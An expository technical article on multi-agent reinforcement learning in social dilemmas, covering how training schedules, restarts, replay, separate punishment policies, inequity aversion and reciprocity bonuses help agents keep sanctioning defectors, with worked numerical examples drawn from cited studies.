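Melting Pot is a set of games and test partners for finding out how trained agents behave among strangers. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) lets agents train in each game as much as the designer likes, but never with the partners used in the tests. The trained agents outnumber the strangers in some tests and are outnumbered by them in others. The main score is the trained agents' average reward.

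*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) expanded the set to more than 50 games and 250 tests. One game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which agents collect tokens for cooperation or defection before each encounter. Its test partners include players that always defect, grim-trigger and tit-for-tat players, and one that cooperates at first and later defects. Another defects from the start but switches to tit-for-tat if the agent punishes it.

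None of these tests alone can identify an agent that punishes selectively. An agent that always defects earns 5 points per round from the partner that cooperates at first, more than a conditional cooperator does, but it does badly against grim trigger. A designer has to compare the results for different partners, because an average can hide the difference.

Leibo and colleagues found that agents could score well in training without learning to defend themselves. In two coordination games, some agents trained to maximise the group's reward did as well in training as selfish agents, but scored closer to random play among strangers. The researchers explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

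Leibo and colleagues also trained selfish agents directly against the test partners, for up to a billion steps, to estimate the best possible score on each test. In Cleanup and a version of Harvest, some of these exploiters failed to reach the highest score because doing well required cooperation. An exploiter can therefore fail because it has not learned the game well enough, even when its target would not punish a defection.

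## Schedules, resets and replay that bring defection back

An exploiter has to discover a defection before other agents can practise against it. A designer who already knows what defection looks like can bring it back directly by scheduling phases with scripted defectors, starting episodes just after a defection, or replaying stored defections. Another approach is to train a punishment policy separately and keep it available, so that ordinary training cannot erase it.

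### Scheduled phases with scripted defectors

The simplest schedule alternates between ordinary play and phases in which the partner follows a script, such as defecting in every round. The agent updates the same policy in both. If the defection phases take up a tenth of all steps, the agent gets as much practice responding to defection as in a pool where it spends a tenth of its steps with defectors. But a schedule leaves long stretches without any defection, during which a neural network's response to defection can drift. Short, frequent defection phases reduce this drift.

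A script that always defects discourages costly fines, and random partners are no better. Frick argues that pricing algorithms cannot learn to collude while their rivals explore, because the best reply to random prices involves no threat. Random play could update each of the 3,375 entries in a standard seller's Q-table 20 times within 67,500 periods. Sellers nevertheless need about a million periods, which Frick attributes to their need for time with rivals that have mostly stopped exploring. A script that returns to cooperation only after punishment would be more useful, as it would be in a training pool.

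Scheduled defection can also make an agent too suspicious. Suppose a new partner defects in the first round, and the agent must judge whether it is a fixed defector or a cooperator that defected by mistake, which cooperators do 1% of the time. If fixed defectors made up 10% of its training partners, the chance that this is one of them is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 92%. If they make up only 0.1% of the partners it meets later, the chance is about 9%. An agent that still used the training estimate would give up on many partners that were about to cooperate again. Giving the scripted games less weight, to match how rare they will be later, would remove this bias, but it would also shrink the updates in the sanction state, which defeats the purpose of the schedule.

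Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, report such pessimism in language models. Groups of four played ten rounds of a public goods game, in which players contribute tokens to a shared pot and can pay to punish each other. Groups that started with this game earned 211.7 tokens on average. Groups that had first played three shorter games, beginning with three-round prisoner's dilemmas, earned 153.6, or 27.4% less. After each game, another model wrote a strategic lesson that went into the players' prompts, and 62% of the players' reasoning traces showed an expectation of betrayal carried over from earlier games.

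When Madmoun and Lahlou kept the same games but replaced the lessons with neutral advice, the groups earned 251.1 tokens, more than groups that had played no earlier games. So the written lessons, not the games, caused the damage. The models' parameters never changed, so training by reward might have a different effect.

### Starting episodes just after a defection

A designer can also start the game just after a defection and let the agents keep playing and learning as usual. In a repeated game where agents remember one round, this only requires setting the previous outcome to one in which a single agent defected. In Harvest, it requires a saved state where a patch has been stripped of apples and the defector is within range of the beam.

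Suppose a share ρ of episodes start in the sanction state, which lasts one step and does not otherwise occur. If these episodes last L steps and ordinary ones last T steps, the state's visitation frequency is

$$d(s)=\frac{\rho}{\rho L+(1-\rho)T}$$

If all episodes last 100 steps and a tenth of them are restarted (ρ = 0.1), d(s) is 0.001, a tenth of what 1% trembles provide. Restarting half the episodes raises d(s) to 0.005 but uses half of all training steps. If those restarted episodes end after 10 steps, d(s) rises to about 0.009 and they use only 9% of the steps. These figures count every step equally. The exact policy-gradient formula discounts later steps, so the first step counts for more, and restarting a tenth of 100-step episodes gives about 0.01 at γ = 0.9.

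Short episodes can make punishment look less worthwhile than it is. In the earlier example of the reform condition, a lasting reform was worth 18 points at γ = 0.9, but only 11 fall within a ten-step episode. For punishment to look worthwhile, its effect on the chance of reform, q, would then have to exceed 0.091 instead of 0.056. The agent can avoid this error by adding an estimate of later reward at the cut-off, if the estimate is accurate.

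Restarts produce the defection, but at an exploration rate of 0.02 the agent still tries its less preferred response in only one of every 100 restarts. A designer using Q-learning can force that response in half the restarts, because the algorithm can learn from actions the agent did not choose.

Restarts, like trembles, teach leniency towards a tit-for-tat partner and reinforce punishment between agents that play win-stay, lose-shift. If the agent is a network that conditions on the whole game so far, the designer also has to begin each restart with a history, such as 50 recorded rounds of cooperation. Otherwise the agent will practise only on defections early in the game.

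The theoretical case for restarts comes from a single-agent proof by Agarwal and colleagues. The proof assumes that the environment is fixed, but partners that learn keep changing it.

Restarts can also be too rare to have much effect. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso restarted their sellers from random past prices every 10,000 steps over 2 million steps of training. That gave 200 restarts, fewer than the 225 states. After training, 914 of the 1,024 pairs of sellers returned to the same prices or price cycle from every possible starting state. Late restarts would therefore have exposed most sellers to unusual prices only briefly, and their punishments failed to deter the most profitable deviations.

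### Replaying stored defections

Algorithms with a replay buffer usually train on random samples from it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that each entry records a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state, and that replay lets an agent keep practising situations it no longer meets. This practice could maintain a punishment that is no longer used, but a standard buffer discards its oldest entries, so the stored defections eventually disappear too.

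A designer could keep sanction episodes in a separate buffer and draw 13 of every 128 training samples from it, so that about a tenth of the samples would come from the sanction state even if nobody defected again. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related experiment with one agent in a maze, where "punishment" means negative reward. Separate buffers for positive and negative experience produced clearer estimates of future penalties than a shared buffer did, and barely changed the estimates of future reward.

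However, stored experience goes out of date when the other agents are also learning. Suppose a partner now responds to punishment with q = 0.2, above the 0.056 needed to make punishing worthwhile. If 80% of the replayed defections date from before the partner learned to respond, when q was 0, the average q in replay is 0.04, which is below that threshold. The agent then learns to let defections pass, although it would learn to punish if it trained only on fresh visits. Replaying old records can also keep an agent punishing after punishment has stopped having any effect.

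Han (2021), in *Understanding algorithmic collusion with experience replay*, found no punishment in sellers trained with replay. Two deep Q-network sellers trained for 2,000 episodes of 500 periods, each starting from random past prices. In every period, each seller drew 128 random samples from its last 2,000 periods. Both settled mostly on prices of 1.47 and 1.51, close to the competitive price of 1.473 and far below the monopoly price of 1.925. Each seller's policy set the same price whatever had happened before, so it could not punish a deviation. When Han forced one seller to deviate, both returned to their usual prices in the next period.

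Han attributes the low prices to random sampling, which breaks up the sequence of events. Training on consecutive periods makes it easier for sellers to coordinate, because the rival's policy changes little from one period to the next. But training on just the latest 128 periods raised prices only slightly. The buffer was also short enough that the exploration rate fell by only about 2% between its oldest and newest entries. Old data may therefore explain only part of the result. Frick's algorithm also learns from stored batches, yet it learned punishments in some runs.

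In another version, each seller stored only the periods in which it earned no more than its rival. This selective replay restored high prices, with both sellers settling at 1.79, but their policies still ignored past prices. When one seller was forced to undercut, the other did not punish it.

One partial remedy for stale data is to label each entry with a "fingerprint", such as the training iteration or the partner's policy version. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the learner can use this label to tell older data from newer. Another partial remedy is to store experience with frozen partners, whose responses never change. A designer could also store only the position after a defection and let the current agents play on from there, which combines replay with restarts. The position stays usable even when the original outcome is out of date.

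### A separate policy for punishment

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, introduced an influential version of this approach, called approximate Markov tit-for-tat. They trained two policies by self-play. The cooperative policy maximised the sum of both agents' rewards, and the selfish policy maximised each agent's own reward. During play, an agent starts with the cooperative policy and calculates how much its partner gains from each departure from it:

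$$D_t=Q_C(s,a)-Q_C(s,a^*)$$

Here a is the partner's action, a* is what the cooperative policy would have chosen, and Q_C is the partner's expected reward if both cooperate afterwards. The agent adds up the partner's gains from deviating. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for k steps, then cooperates again. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than it gained. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that even a fully informed partner does best by cooperating, if the values are exact and mutual cooperation is worth sufficiently more than mutual defection in every state.

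They tested this in Coins, a two-player game. A player earns 1 point for collecting any coin, and the other player loses 2 points if the coin was their colour. The table gives average points per game. Grim trigger here switches permanently to the selfish policy after any action that differs from the cooperative policy's choice.

| Strategy | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a selfish partner, compared with playing selfishly | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of playing selfishly |
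|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative policy | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Selfish policy | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat was the only one of these strategies that made cooperating more rewarding than defecting for the partner, and it lost 5 of the 68 points available from full cooperation. Grim trigger failed because it treated harmless differences in movement as defections. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new selfish agent against a fixed tit-for-tat agent, the new agent learned to cooperate.

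Unvisited states were again a problem when calculating the partner's gain. Cooperative agents never take each other's coins, so a network trained on their play may misjudge what taking one is worth. Lerer and Peysakhovich mostly avoided this by simulating the game forward from each choice, which takes a lot of computation during play. They also tried a second training phase, in which one player mixed cooperative, selfish and random behaviour while the other kept cooperating. The resulting estimates could maintain cooperation, but less efficiently than simulation did.

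The selfish policy also learns only from games between selfish agents, which may not resemble the moment when cooperation breaks down. Its punishments remain available because training has ended and a rule decides when to use them. The pricing rule in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) was learned with Q-learning but is fixed during use, so it also keeps its punishment. It punishes a deviation for one period and then returns to the high price.

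Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2020), in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, removed the need for advance training. Their agents update separate Q-tables for cooperation, for retaliation against each player, and for what each player could gain by defecting. All the tables learn from the same experience, so an agent can switch to retaliation and back without relearning either. The number of games it spends retaliating is

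$$K=\left\lceil\frac{V^d-V^c}{V^c-V^r}\right\rceil$$

where V^d, V^c and V^r are the defector's payoffs from defecting, cooperating and facing retaliation, and the brackets mean rounding up. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, K is 1. But a defection followed by one retaliation averages 3 points, exactly what cooperation pays. This tie may explain why Jacq and colleagues found that one extra retaliation made the agents noticeably more robust.

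In 20 runs of each game, selfish learners never scored higher against these agents than another cooperative agent did. The method requires symmetric games in which everyone observes all actions and rewards. The agents also share a random seed so that they explore at the same time. Otherwise, they could mistake each other's exploration for defection and retaliate.

In learning tit-for-tat, from Clifton and Riché's *Towards cooperation in learning games* (2020), the agent trains one network on the sum of both players' rewards and another on the negative of its partner's reward. After each 20-step episode, it tests statistically whether a partner learning to cooperate could plausibly have produced the actions it observed. If not, it uses the second network for one episode and announces that it is punishing. A partner of the same type then doesn't retaliate, and it stops updating its cooperative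 network during the punishment so that the episode doesn't distort what that network has learned.

The second network is trained to hurt a defector regardless of the effect on the agent's own reward. Against a selfish learner that kept defecting, the agent kept punishing and earned little. It came to cooperate with copies of itself and with exploiters designed to get around its test. Clifton and Riché also calculated equilibrium payoffs for the first 4,000 steps of a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives −1 and mutual defection gives −2. The tit-for-tat side received −1.23, and a side that could choose an exploiter received −1.08. Some exploitation is therefore advantageous before cooperation becomes stable.

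These three methods use the partner's rewards. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) replaces those rewards with an estimate. An agent predicts its partner's reply and evaluates the outcome with its own Q-function as if the two had swapped places. It adds this value when learning to cooperate and subtracts it when learning to punish. The agent switches to punishment for a fixed number of steps when its partner's actions have been worth much less to it than expected.

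Morri and colleagues paired this agent with a partner trained by proximal policy optimisation, which ended in mutual defection when it trained with a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. The pair's total rose from 2 points per round to 5.99 out of a possible 6, whether the two policies were frozen or still learning. Without the switch, the cooperative agent earned 0.7 points while its partner earned 3.7.

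Punishment by zapping was less useful in the two-player version of Cleanup. The agent with the switch attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 31,000 for an agent that only cooperated. Its partner cleaned more, but total reward averaged 16, compared with 18 without punishment and 14 when the partner trained with a copy of itself. Results varied widely between runs, so the difference between 16 and 18 is uncertain.

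A designer can also pretrain the ability to recognise defection. Tang and colleagues trained a network to predict which actions by others would hurt the agent most, then froze it while the agent learned to act. When they replaced it with an untrained network, collective reward in a version of Coins fell from 24.6 to 0.01.

### Partner curricula and direct tests

An automatic curriculum could control when defection returns, but existing ones target other kinds of games. *TRACED* (2025) describes MAESTRO, for competitive games, and RACCOON, for cooperative ones. Both favour partners with which the agent scores far below its best possible score. In a social dilemma, this would again give the agent practice at exploiting cooperators. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that MAESTRO keeps a separate buffer of training situations for each partner because estimates of the shortfall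 become inaccurate when partners change. The closest counterpart in social dilemmas is the mixed pool of Weis and colleagues, but they fixed its proportions in advance.

Very little of this research directly tests whether agents retain a punishment. Such a test would train agents until they cooperate, continue training long after defections have stopped, and then force a defection. It would compare agents that had scheduled defections, restarts or replayed sanction episodes with agents that had none. No such comparison appears to exist for any of these methods. Among the replay studies, Han's forced deviations came closest, but the agents had no learned punishment to retain. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined 1,024 pairs trained with restarts but only five trained without them. Tang and colleagues tested punishment against scripted partners, but a fixed rule controlled the punishment,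 so the test could not show whether learning alone would have preserved it.

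## Inequity aversion: rewarding agents for closing gaps

Reintroducing defection is of little use if agents then get more reward by leaving it unpunished. A designer can change this by adding an *intrinsic reward*, an extra term on top of the *environment reward* that the task provides. One such term, inequity aversion, penalises an agent whenever its environment reward differs from that of the others. An agent that has fallen behind can therefore gain at once by fining whoever is ahead, because the fine narrows the gap.

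### Envy, guilt and credible threats

The formula comes from economics. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people care about how their payoff compares with other people's. In a game with n players and payoffs x₁ to xₙ, player i's utility is

$$U_i = x_i-\frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_j-x_i,0)-\frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_i-x_j,0)$$

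The weight α measures the dislike of being behind, or envy, and β the dislike of being ahead, or guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1. With a single opponent, a player who is ahead and has β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the opponent. At β = 1 the player would throw a dollar away to reduce the lead, which they consider implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player who is behind will give up a dollar to reduce the opponent's payoff by (1+α)/α dollars, which is 1.25 dollars at α = 4.

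Envy can make a threat of punishment credible. Fehr and Schmidt analyse a public goods game in which players first contribute to a shared pot and can then pay c for every point they take from somebody else. Purely selfish players never punish, so they never contribute either. A single envious player among them will punish a lone free rider if

$$c<\frac{\alpha}{(n-1)(1+\alpha)}$$

This player also needs enough guilt not to free-ride. Everyone can then contribute in full, because the enforcer would cut a free rider's payoff to match the enforcer's own. The enforcer never has to punish in this equilibrium, but there is also an equilibrium in which nobody contributes.

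Experiments with people fit this account. In groups of four whose members could punish each other, about 80% of people contributed everything in the final round, when reforming a free rider could bring no later benefit. In studies without punishment, 73% of 1,042 people contributed nothing in the final round.

### From payoffs to reward traces

In Harvest and Cleanup, agents eat apples at different moments. A comparison of rewards on a single step would make an agent envy whoever had just eaten. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare *traces*, running totals in which older rewards gradually fade:

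$$e_j^t=\gamma\lambda\,e_j^{t-1}+r_j^t$$

Here r is the environment reward, γ is the discount factor, and λ sets how fast the total fades. The agent learns from the reward

$$u_i^t=r_i^t-\alpha_i B_i^t-\beta_i L_i^t$$

B is the average amount by which the other agents' traces exceed the agent's own, counting zero for any agent that is not ahead. L is the agent's average lead over the others, calculated the same way. The formula printed in Hughes and colleagues' paper mixes up two indices in the term for being ahead, so this version follows Fehr and Schmidt. Each agent can observe everyone's trace at every step. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

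A guilt weight of 0.05 looks negligible, but it applies again on every step until the trace has faded. Suppose γλ is 0.97. One apple then adds 1 to the trace on the first step, 0.97 on the next, and about 33 over all steps together. If an agent without envy is ahead of a share x of the others, one more apple brings a total guilt penalty of

$$\frac{\beta x}{1-\gamma\lambda}$$

if later steps count in full. At β = 0.05 this exceeds the apple's value of 1 once the agent is ahead of more than 60% of the others. Fehr and Schmidt's limit of β < 1 therefore no longer stops agents from wasting payoff. For that, β would have to stay below 1 − γλ, or 0.03 in this example.

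### One fine, step by step

In a group of five agents with α = 5 and β = 0.05, one agent has a trace of 2 and the others have 6, 0, 0 and 0. The table shows what the agent with a trace of 2 loses in one step, ignoring decay, if it fines no one, fines the richest agent, or fines one of the agents at 0.

| | No fine | Fine the richest agent | Fine a poor agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own trace | 2 | 1 | 1 |
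| Trace of the agent it fines | – | −44 | −50 |
| Envy penalty | 5 | 0 | 6.25 |
| Guilt penalty | 0.075 | 0.6 | 0.66 |
| Points paid for the fine | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total loss | 5.075 | 1.6 | 7.91 |

Without a fine, the agent is 4 points behind one other agent, which adds an envy penalty of 5/4 × 4 = 5. It is 2 points ahead of three others, which adds a guilt penalty of 0.05/4 × 6 = 0.075. Fining the richest agent reduces the total loss from 5.075 to 1.6, an immediate gain of 3.475 points for the agent. The group loses 51 points of environment reward.

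The later gain is much larger because the traces fade slowly. If γλ is 0.97 and nobody earns anything more, the penalties total about 169 points without the fine and 20 with it.

Fining can therefore be worthwhile without meeting the reform condition. An agent with strong envy increases its net reward by fining even a fixed defector or a cooperator that defected by accident, as long as the target is far enough ahead. Training pools and restarts that would otherwise teach an agent to stop fining could then reinforce fining instead. The drawback is that the agent has no reason to stop fining a target that never reforms.

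The calculation also leaves out how the richer agent got its apples, so the result is the same whether that agent stripped a patch bare or was merely lucky. The lead needed to make an agent a target can also be small. When the three poorer agents have zero points, fining immediately raises the punisher's reward if the richest agent leads by more than about 1.25 points, little more than one apple. If those three are level with the punisher, the lead has to exceed about 4.25 points, because the punisher loses points by fining and falls behind them as well.

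The fixed size of the fine adds to the waste. The beam takes 50 points to close a gap of 4, whereas Fehr and Schmidt's enforcer takes just enough to bring the free rider down to its own level.

A fine can also provoke retaliation. The target now has a trace of −44, and if it has the same weights, its envy penalty is about 221 points per step. Fining its punisher in return would reduce its loss in that step to about 170, an immediate gain of 51 points, which is about 15 times the gain from the first fine. A selfish target has no such incentive, so a group with one envious agent is safer than a group in which every agent is envious.

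### Envy in Harvest, guilt in Cleanup

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five in both games and compared them with ordinary policy-gradient agents. Envy worked in Harvest, where a single envious agent fined the others when they over-harvested, and the group left enough apples unpicked for more to keep growing. Guilt helped only slightly in that game.

The results were reversed in Cleanup. Envy did not increase cooperation, but when all five agents were guilty, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste and the group's collective return was high.

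Hughes and colleagues' explanation is that agents learn something different from each signal. A guilty agent in Cleanup soon learns that cleaning reduces its penalty, because cleaning creates apples for others to eat. Guilt is a much vaguer guide in Harvest, where the effect of leaving an apple depends on the constantly changing arrangement of apples. A fine, by contrast, can penalize an agent while it is over-harvesting. In Cleanup, fining a free rider may push it to try something new, but does not make cleaning more attractive. Envy may even discourage cleaning, since an agent that cleans falls behind those that eat. Fehr and Schmidt found the same effect in games without punishment, where stronger envy makes cooperation harder to sustain.

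Hughes and colleagues also argue that the order of learning matters. In Harvest, agents first learn to grab apples, so an envious agent meets plenty of defection while it is still learning to use the beam. In Cleanup, some agents learn to clean first, and policing has no chance to develop. This is the visitation problem early in training. Envy makes fining worthwhile, but the agent must still visit sanction states to learn that.

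When Hughes and colleagues delayed the intrinsic reward, guilt no longer helped in Cleanup and envy no longer helped in Harvest. Agents learned to police effectively only when the envy penalty coincided with the over-harvesting. This suggests that the immediate effect on the agent's own reward drives the learning, since the long-term benefit of a sustainable harvest was available with or without the delay.

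### What each signal costs

Hughes and colleagues called envy in Harvest "grossly inefficient". The agents ate many more apples, but the group lost a huge amount of reward to fines.

Guilt avoids these losses because it does not rely on punishment. It lowers the reward for defecting, and it makes an agent less willing to fine. An agent with β = 0.05 and no envy would lose 1.525 points by fining in the worked example. As a result, guilty agents have no threat against a selfish one, and Hughes and colleagues describe them as quite exploitable. Cooperation in Cleanup needed a large proportion of guilty agents.

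A simple model from the same paper shows why the number of agents with guilt matters. Suppose a defector earns d and a cooperator c in the short term, and a share x of a large group cooperates. The average payoff is d − (d−c)x. A defector with guilt weight b is ahead of this average by (d−c)x, so guilt lowers its reward by b(d−c)x. Cooperating becomes the better choice only when bx exceeds 1. With lasting traces and steady incomes, b is β/(1−γλ), which gives the same 60% threshold at β = 0.05 and γλ = 0.97. Agents without guilt defect whatever the others do, so all the cooperators must be agents with guilt.

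Envy also leads to destruction. Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms and gave one of them twice as many apples. The poorer agent could press a button that removed all the apples the other had not yet collected. Pressing it earned no apples, so selfish agents had no reason to do it, but envious agents did. The richer agent had not defected and had started the game with the larger supply. By contrast, guilty agents in another version gave away apples from their own supply.

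### Later experiments

Newer results support guilt in Cleanup more firmly than envy in Harvest. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) rebuilt the inequity-averse agent with proximal policy optimisation and chose its weights separately for each game. They trained each chosen version from scratch eight times. The table compares the collective return per episode of inequity-averse agents with that of ordinary selfish agents.

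| Game and group size | Selfish agents | Inequity-averse agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, 3 agents | 373 | 820 |
| Cleanup, 5 agents | 248 | 964 |
| Cleanup, 7 agents | 313 | 345 |
| Harvest, 7 agents | 211 | −1,935 |

With five agents in Cleanup, the poorest agent's return also rose, from 5 to 96. With seven, the improvement was far smaller than the variation between runs. For groups of three and seven, the search over weights selected α = 0 (no envy) and β = 0.03. With stronger guilt, agents in groups of five harvested nothing in any tuning run, as the calculation with lasting traces predicts.

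The average total in Harvest was −1,935. Only the beam can produce a negative total, so this average requires at least 38 hits per episode. But the 95% interval is 4,576 points either way, which is just what one run near −15,500 and seven runs near zero would give. Agents in one group apparently hit one another about 300 times per episode, while the other groups harvested almost nothing. Mohamed and colleagues report both failures, and in both cases the agents did worse than selfish agents.

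This does not directly contradict the earlier success with one envious agent in five, because Mohamed and colleagues used seven agents with identical weights, a different map that the agents could see in full, and a different learning algorithm. The feud in the worked example could explain part of the difference, since every target in their groups could have the same motive for revenge. In groups of nine, the average fell to −12,818. Most of the other agents with a social term in their objective also had large losses at that size, so envy cannot be the whole explanation.

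*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022; manuscript posted in 2026) tested pairs of agents. In Harvest, inequity-averse pairs earned 0.43 points per step, less than the 0.49 of selfish pairs, and left hardly any apples by the end. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference means little. The failure to conserve apples is more informative. Rewards in these pairs were almost equal, at 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect equality. If both agents strip the map equally fast, neither gets ahead, so neither is penalised for inequity.

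In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues saw heavy losses at the start of training, when untrained agents often fired the punishment beam at random. All types of agent, including the inequity-averse ones, then quickly learned not to punish each other. Both inequity-averse agents cleaned regularly in only two of ten runs. With Wei and colleagues' own method, which rewards an agent for the other's future earnings as well as for equality, both agents did so in nine. The method also earned 0.72 points per step in Harvest. But its agents tended not to punish free riders either, so these results don't show whether it can maintain a threat of punishment.

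Counting expected future rewards can also improve inequity aversion itself. A trace counts only past rewards, so an agent that has just cleaned the river is treated as poor even when apples are about to grow for it. An agent that has just eaten is treated as rich and receives a guilt penalty. Mohamed and colleagues added to each trace an estimate of what the agent would earn from its current position. They also replaced the other agents' true rewards with estimates from a model each agent learned from its own experience.

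In Cleanup with five agents, this version produced 1,353 apples per episode. Each agent ate roughly a fifth of them and did roughly a fifth of the cleaning. But when agents could see only their own surroundings, their forecasts of the others' prospects were wrong and the method produced no apples.

### Telling defection from good fortune

Permanent differences between agents make the problem of luck worse. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) trained ten agents in a version of Harvest where five earned 0.5 points per apple and five earned 1.5. The beam in this version removes its target from the game for 25 steps instead of fining it. Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents fell so far behind that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples.

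A related method penalises an agent when the balance between its own and the others' rewards differs from a target. When the target was equality, agents that received less reward per apple mainly shot those that received more, punishing them for the difference. Both types fired equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game.

Demir and colleagues suggest comparing each agent with its own past range:

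$$\text{rescaled trace}=\frac{\text{current trace}-\text{lowest trace so far}}{\text{highest trace so far}-\text{lowest trace so far}}$$

Suppose one agent's trace is 5 in a range from 0 to 10, and another's is 15 in a range from 0 to 30. Both traces normalize to 0.5, so neither agent counts as worse off than the other. Demir and colleagues combined this normalization with stronger weights for advantaged agents and with estimates that agents pass on when they meet. In Harvest, both types of agent then harvested, and they zapped each other less.

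Rescaling is a flawed guide to punishment because an agent that steadily over-harvests also raises its own maximum. Once its income settles, its rescaled value is close to 1, the same as for an agent that has steadily held back. Rescaling can therefore hide a persistent defector as well as an agent whose income is naturally high. It also doesn't correct for short-lived luck, because an agent that happens to find several apples still moves up within its own range.

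A more direct remedy is to compare what agents do instead of what they earn. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) applies an intrinsic reward with the same two-sided shape to contributions. Agents lose most when they contribute less than the group's average (weight 2.4 to 3.0) and lose a little when they contribute more (weight 0.16 to 0.20). A lucky agent that contributes its share triggers no penalty. But an agent can close this kind of gap by changing its own contribution, so the term encourages contributing but doesn't reward fining others.

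Tang and colleagues' method flags actions that reduce the punisher's own reward, which comes closer to identifying defection. An agent that finds more apples without harming anyone should not trigger it. The method does not use income gaps, so it is an alternative to inequity aversion rather than a test of it.

### When over-harvesting stops

Hughes and colleagues' experiments do not show whether an envious agent would keep its fining response after defection had disappeared. In their Harvest groups, fines still took away a large part of the reward from apples, so the agents were using the fining beam regularly.

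If all gaps closed, no one would be ahead of the agent, so the envy term in its reward would be zero. The agent would get no practice at fining, and its network's response could drift. Fehr and Schmidt's enforcer keeps its threat indefinitely because its preferences directly determine what it would do. In a trained agent, the preference is part of the reward but the response is part of the policy, so the response can fade while the preference stays the same. If defection returned while the agent was still learning, the intrinsic reward would again favour fining and could rebuild the response. This could not happen if the designer had frozen the agent's policy.

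In practice, chance differences in harvests may keep the gaps from ever closing. Suppose each agent finds an apple on 20% of steps, purely by chance, and γλ is 0.97. The difference between two agents' traces then has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so a given partner is more than 1.25 points ahead about 30% of the time and more than 4.25 points ahead about 3% of the time. In the two versions of the worked example, fining had an immediate net benefit at these leads. An envious agent would therefore keep having reasons to fire, even in a group that harvests sustainably.

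This luck could keep agents fining each other, but they would mostly fine agents that have not defected. Rescaling incomes or comparing contributions would reduce these mistakes, but would also give agents less practice at fining. A designer who makes envy track defection more closely would then need another source of sanction states, such as scripted defectors or restarts.

A forced-deviation test could show what an envious agent has learned. After a long period of sustainable harvesting, the researchers would turn learning off and make another agent strip a patch. In a comparison run, they would give that other agent the same number of extra apples without letting it harvest the patch. If the envious agent fines it in both runs, it is reacting to income, but if it fines only the over-harvesting, it has kept a punishment for defection. None of the inequity-aversion experiments described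 here included this comparison.

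## Reciprocity bonuses: rewarding agents for answering in kind

A reciprocity bonus rewards an agent for returning the harm or help it has received, so punishing a defector can raise the agent's total reward even if the defector never reforms. The bonus depends on how agents treat each other, whereas an envious agent compares incomes and may fine a neighbour that was merely lucky.

### Innovators and imitators

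*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) trained two kinds of agent together. *Innovators* are selfish and learn only from the environment reward. *Imitators* also receive the environment reward, but lose reward when they treat others better or worse than the innovator does. If the innovator defects, the imitators soon defect too, which lowers the innovator's reward. The innovator can therefore learn that it earns more reward by cooperating.

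The penalty requires a measure of how well an agent treats others, which Eccles and colleagues call *niceness*. The niceness of an innovator's action is its estimated effect on the imitator's future reward:

$$n(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

V(s) is the imitator's expected discounted reward when the innovator is in state s, and Q(s,a) is that expected reward once the innovator takes action a there. The difference, Q(s,a) − V(s), is the usual formula for an advantage, except that the innovator acts and the imitator gets the reward. A neural network learns both quantities from the innovator's behaviour and the imitator's rewards.

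Past actions count for less as time passes. At step t, an agent's running niceness is

$$N_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t} m^{\,t-i}\,n(s_i,a_i)$$

where the memory factor m was 0.95 in every experiment. The imitator's penalty is the squared gap between its own niceness and the innovator's, (N_im − N_inv)². It works out its own niceness with the same network, as if it were in the innovator's place.

Eccles and colleagues also tested hand-written measures of niceness. In Coins, an agent scored −1 each time it took a coin of the other player's colour. In Cleanup, it scored 1 each time it removed waste. In Harvest, each time it ate an apple, it scored the number of other apples nearby, up to three.

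### One defection and how it fades

In Eccles and colleagues' Coins experiment, the trained network assigned an average niceness of −0.35 to taking the other player's coin and about 0 to other actions. Suppose both agents start at 0 and the innovator takes one of the imitator's coins. The table shows the imitator's penalty at later steps if it has done nothing, and if it takes one of the innovator's coins at that step.

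| Steps since the defection | Innovator's niceness | Penalty if the imitator does nothing | Penalty if it retaliates now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.35 | 0.123 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.27 | 0.073 | 0.006 |
| 10 | −0.21 | 0.044 | 0.020 |
| 14 | −0.17 | 0.029 | 0.032 |
| 20 | −0.13 | 0.016 | 0.050 |

For 13 steps, retaliating reduces the penalty. After that, the old defection counts for less than half of a new one, so retaliating would leave the imitator further from the innovator than doing nothing would. A memory factor of 0.99 would extend the 13-step period to 68 steps, and a factor of 0.8 would cut it to three.

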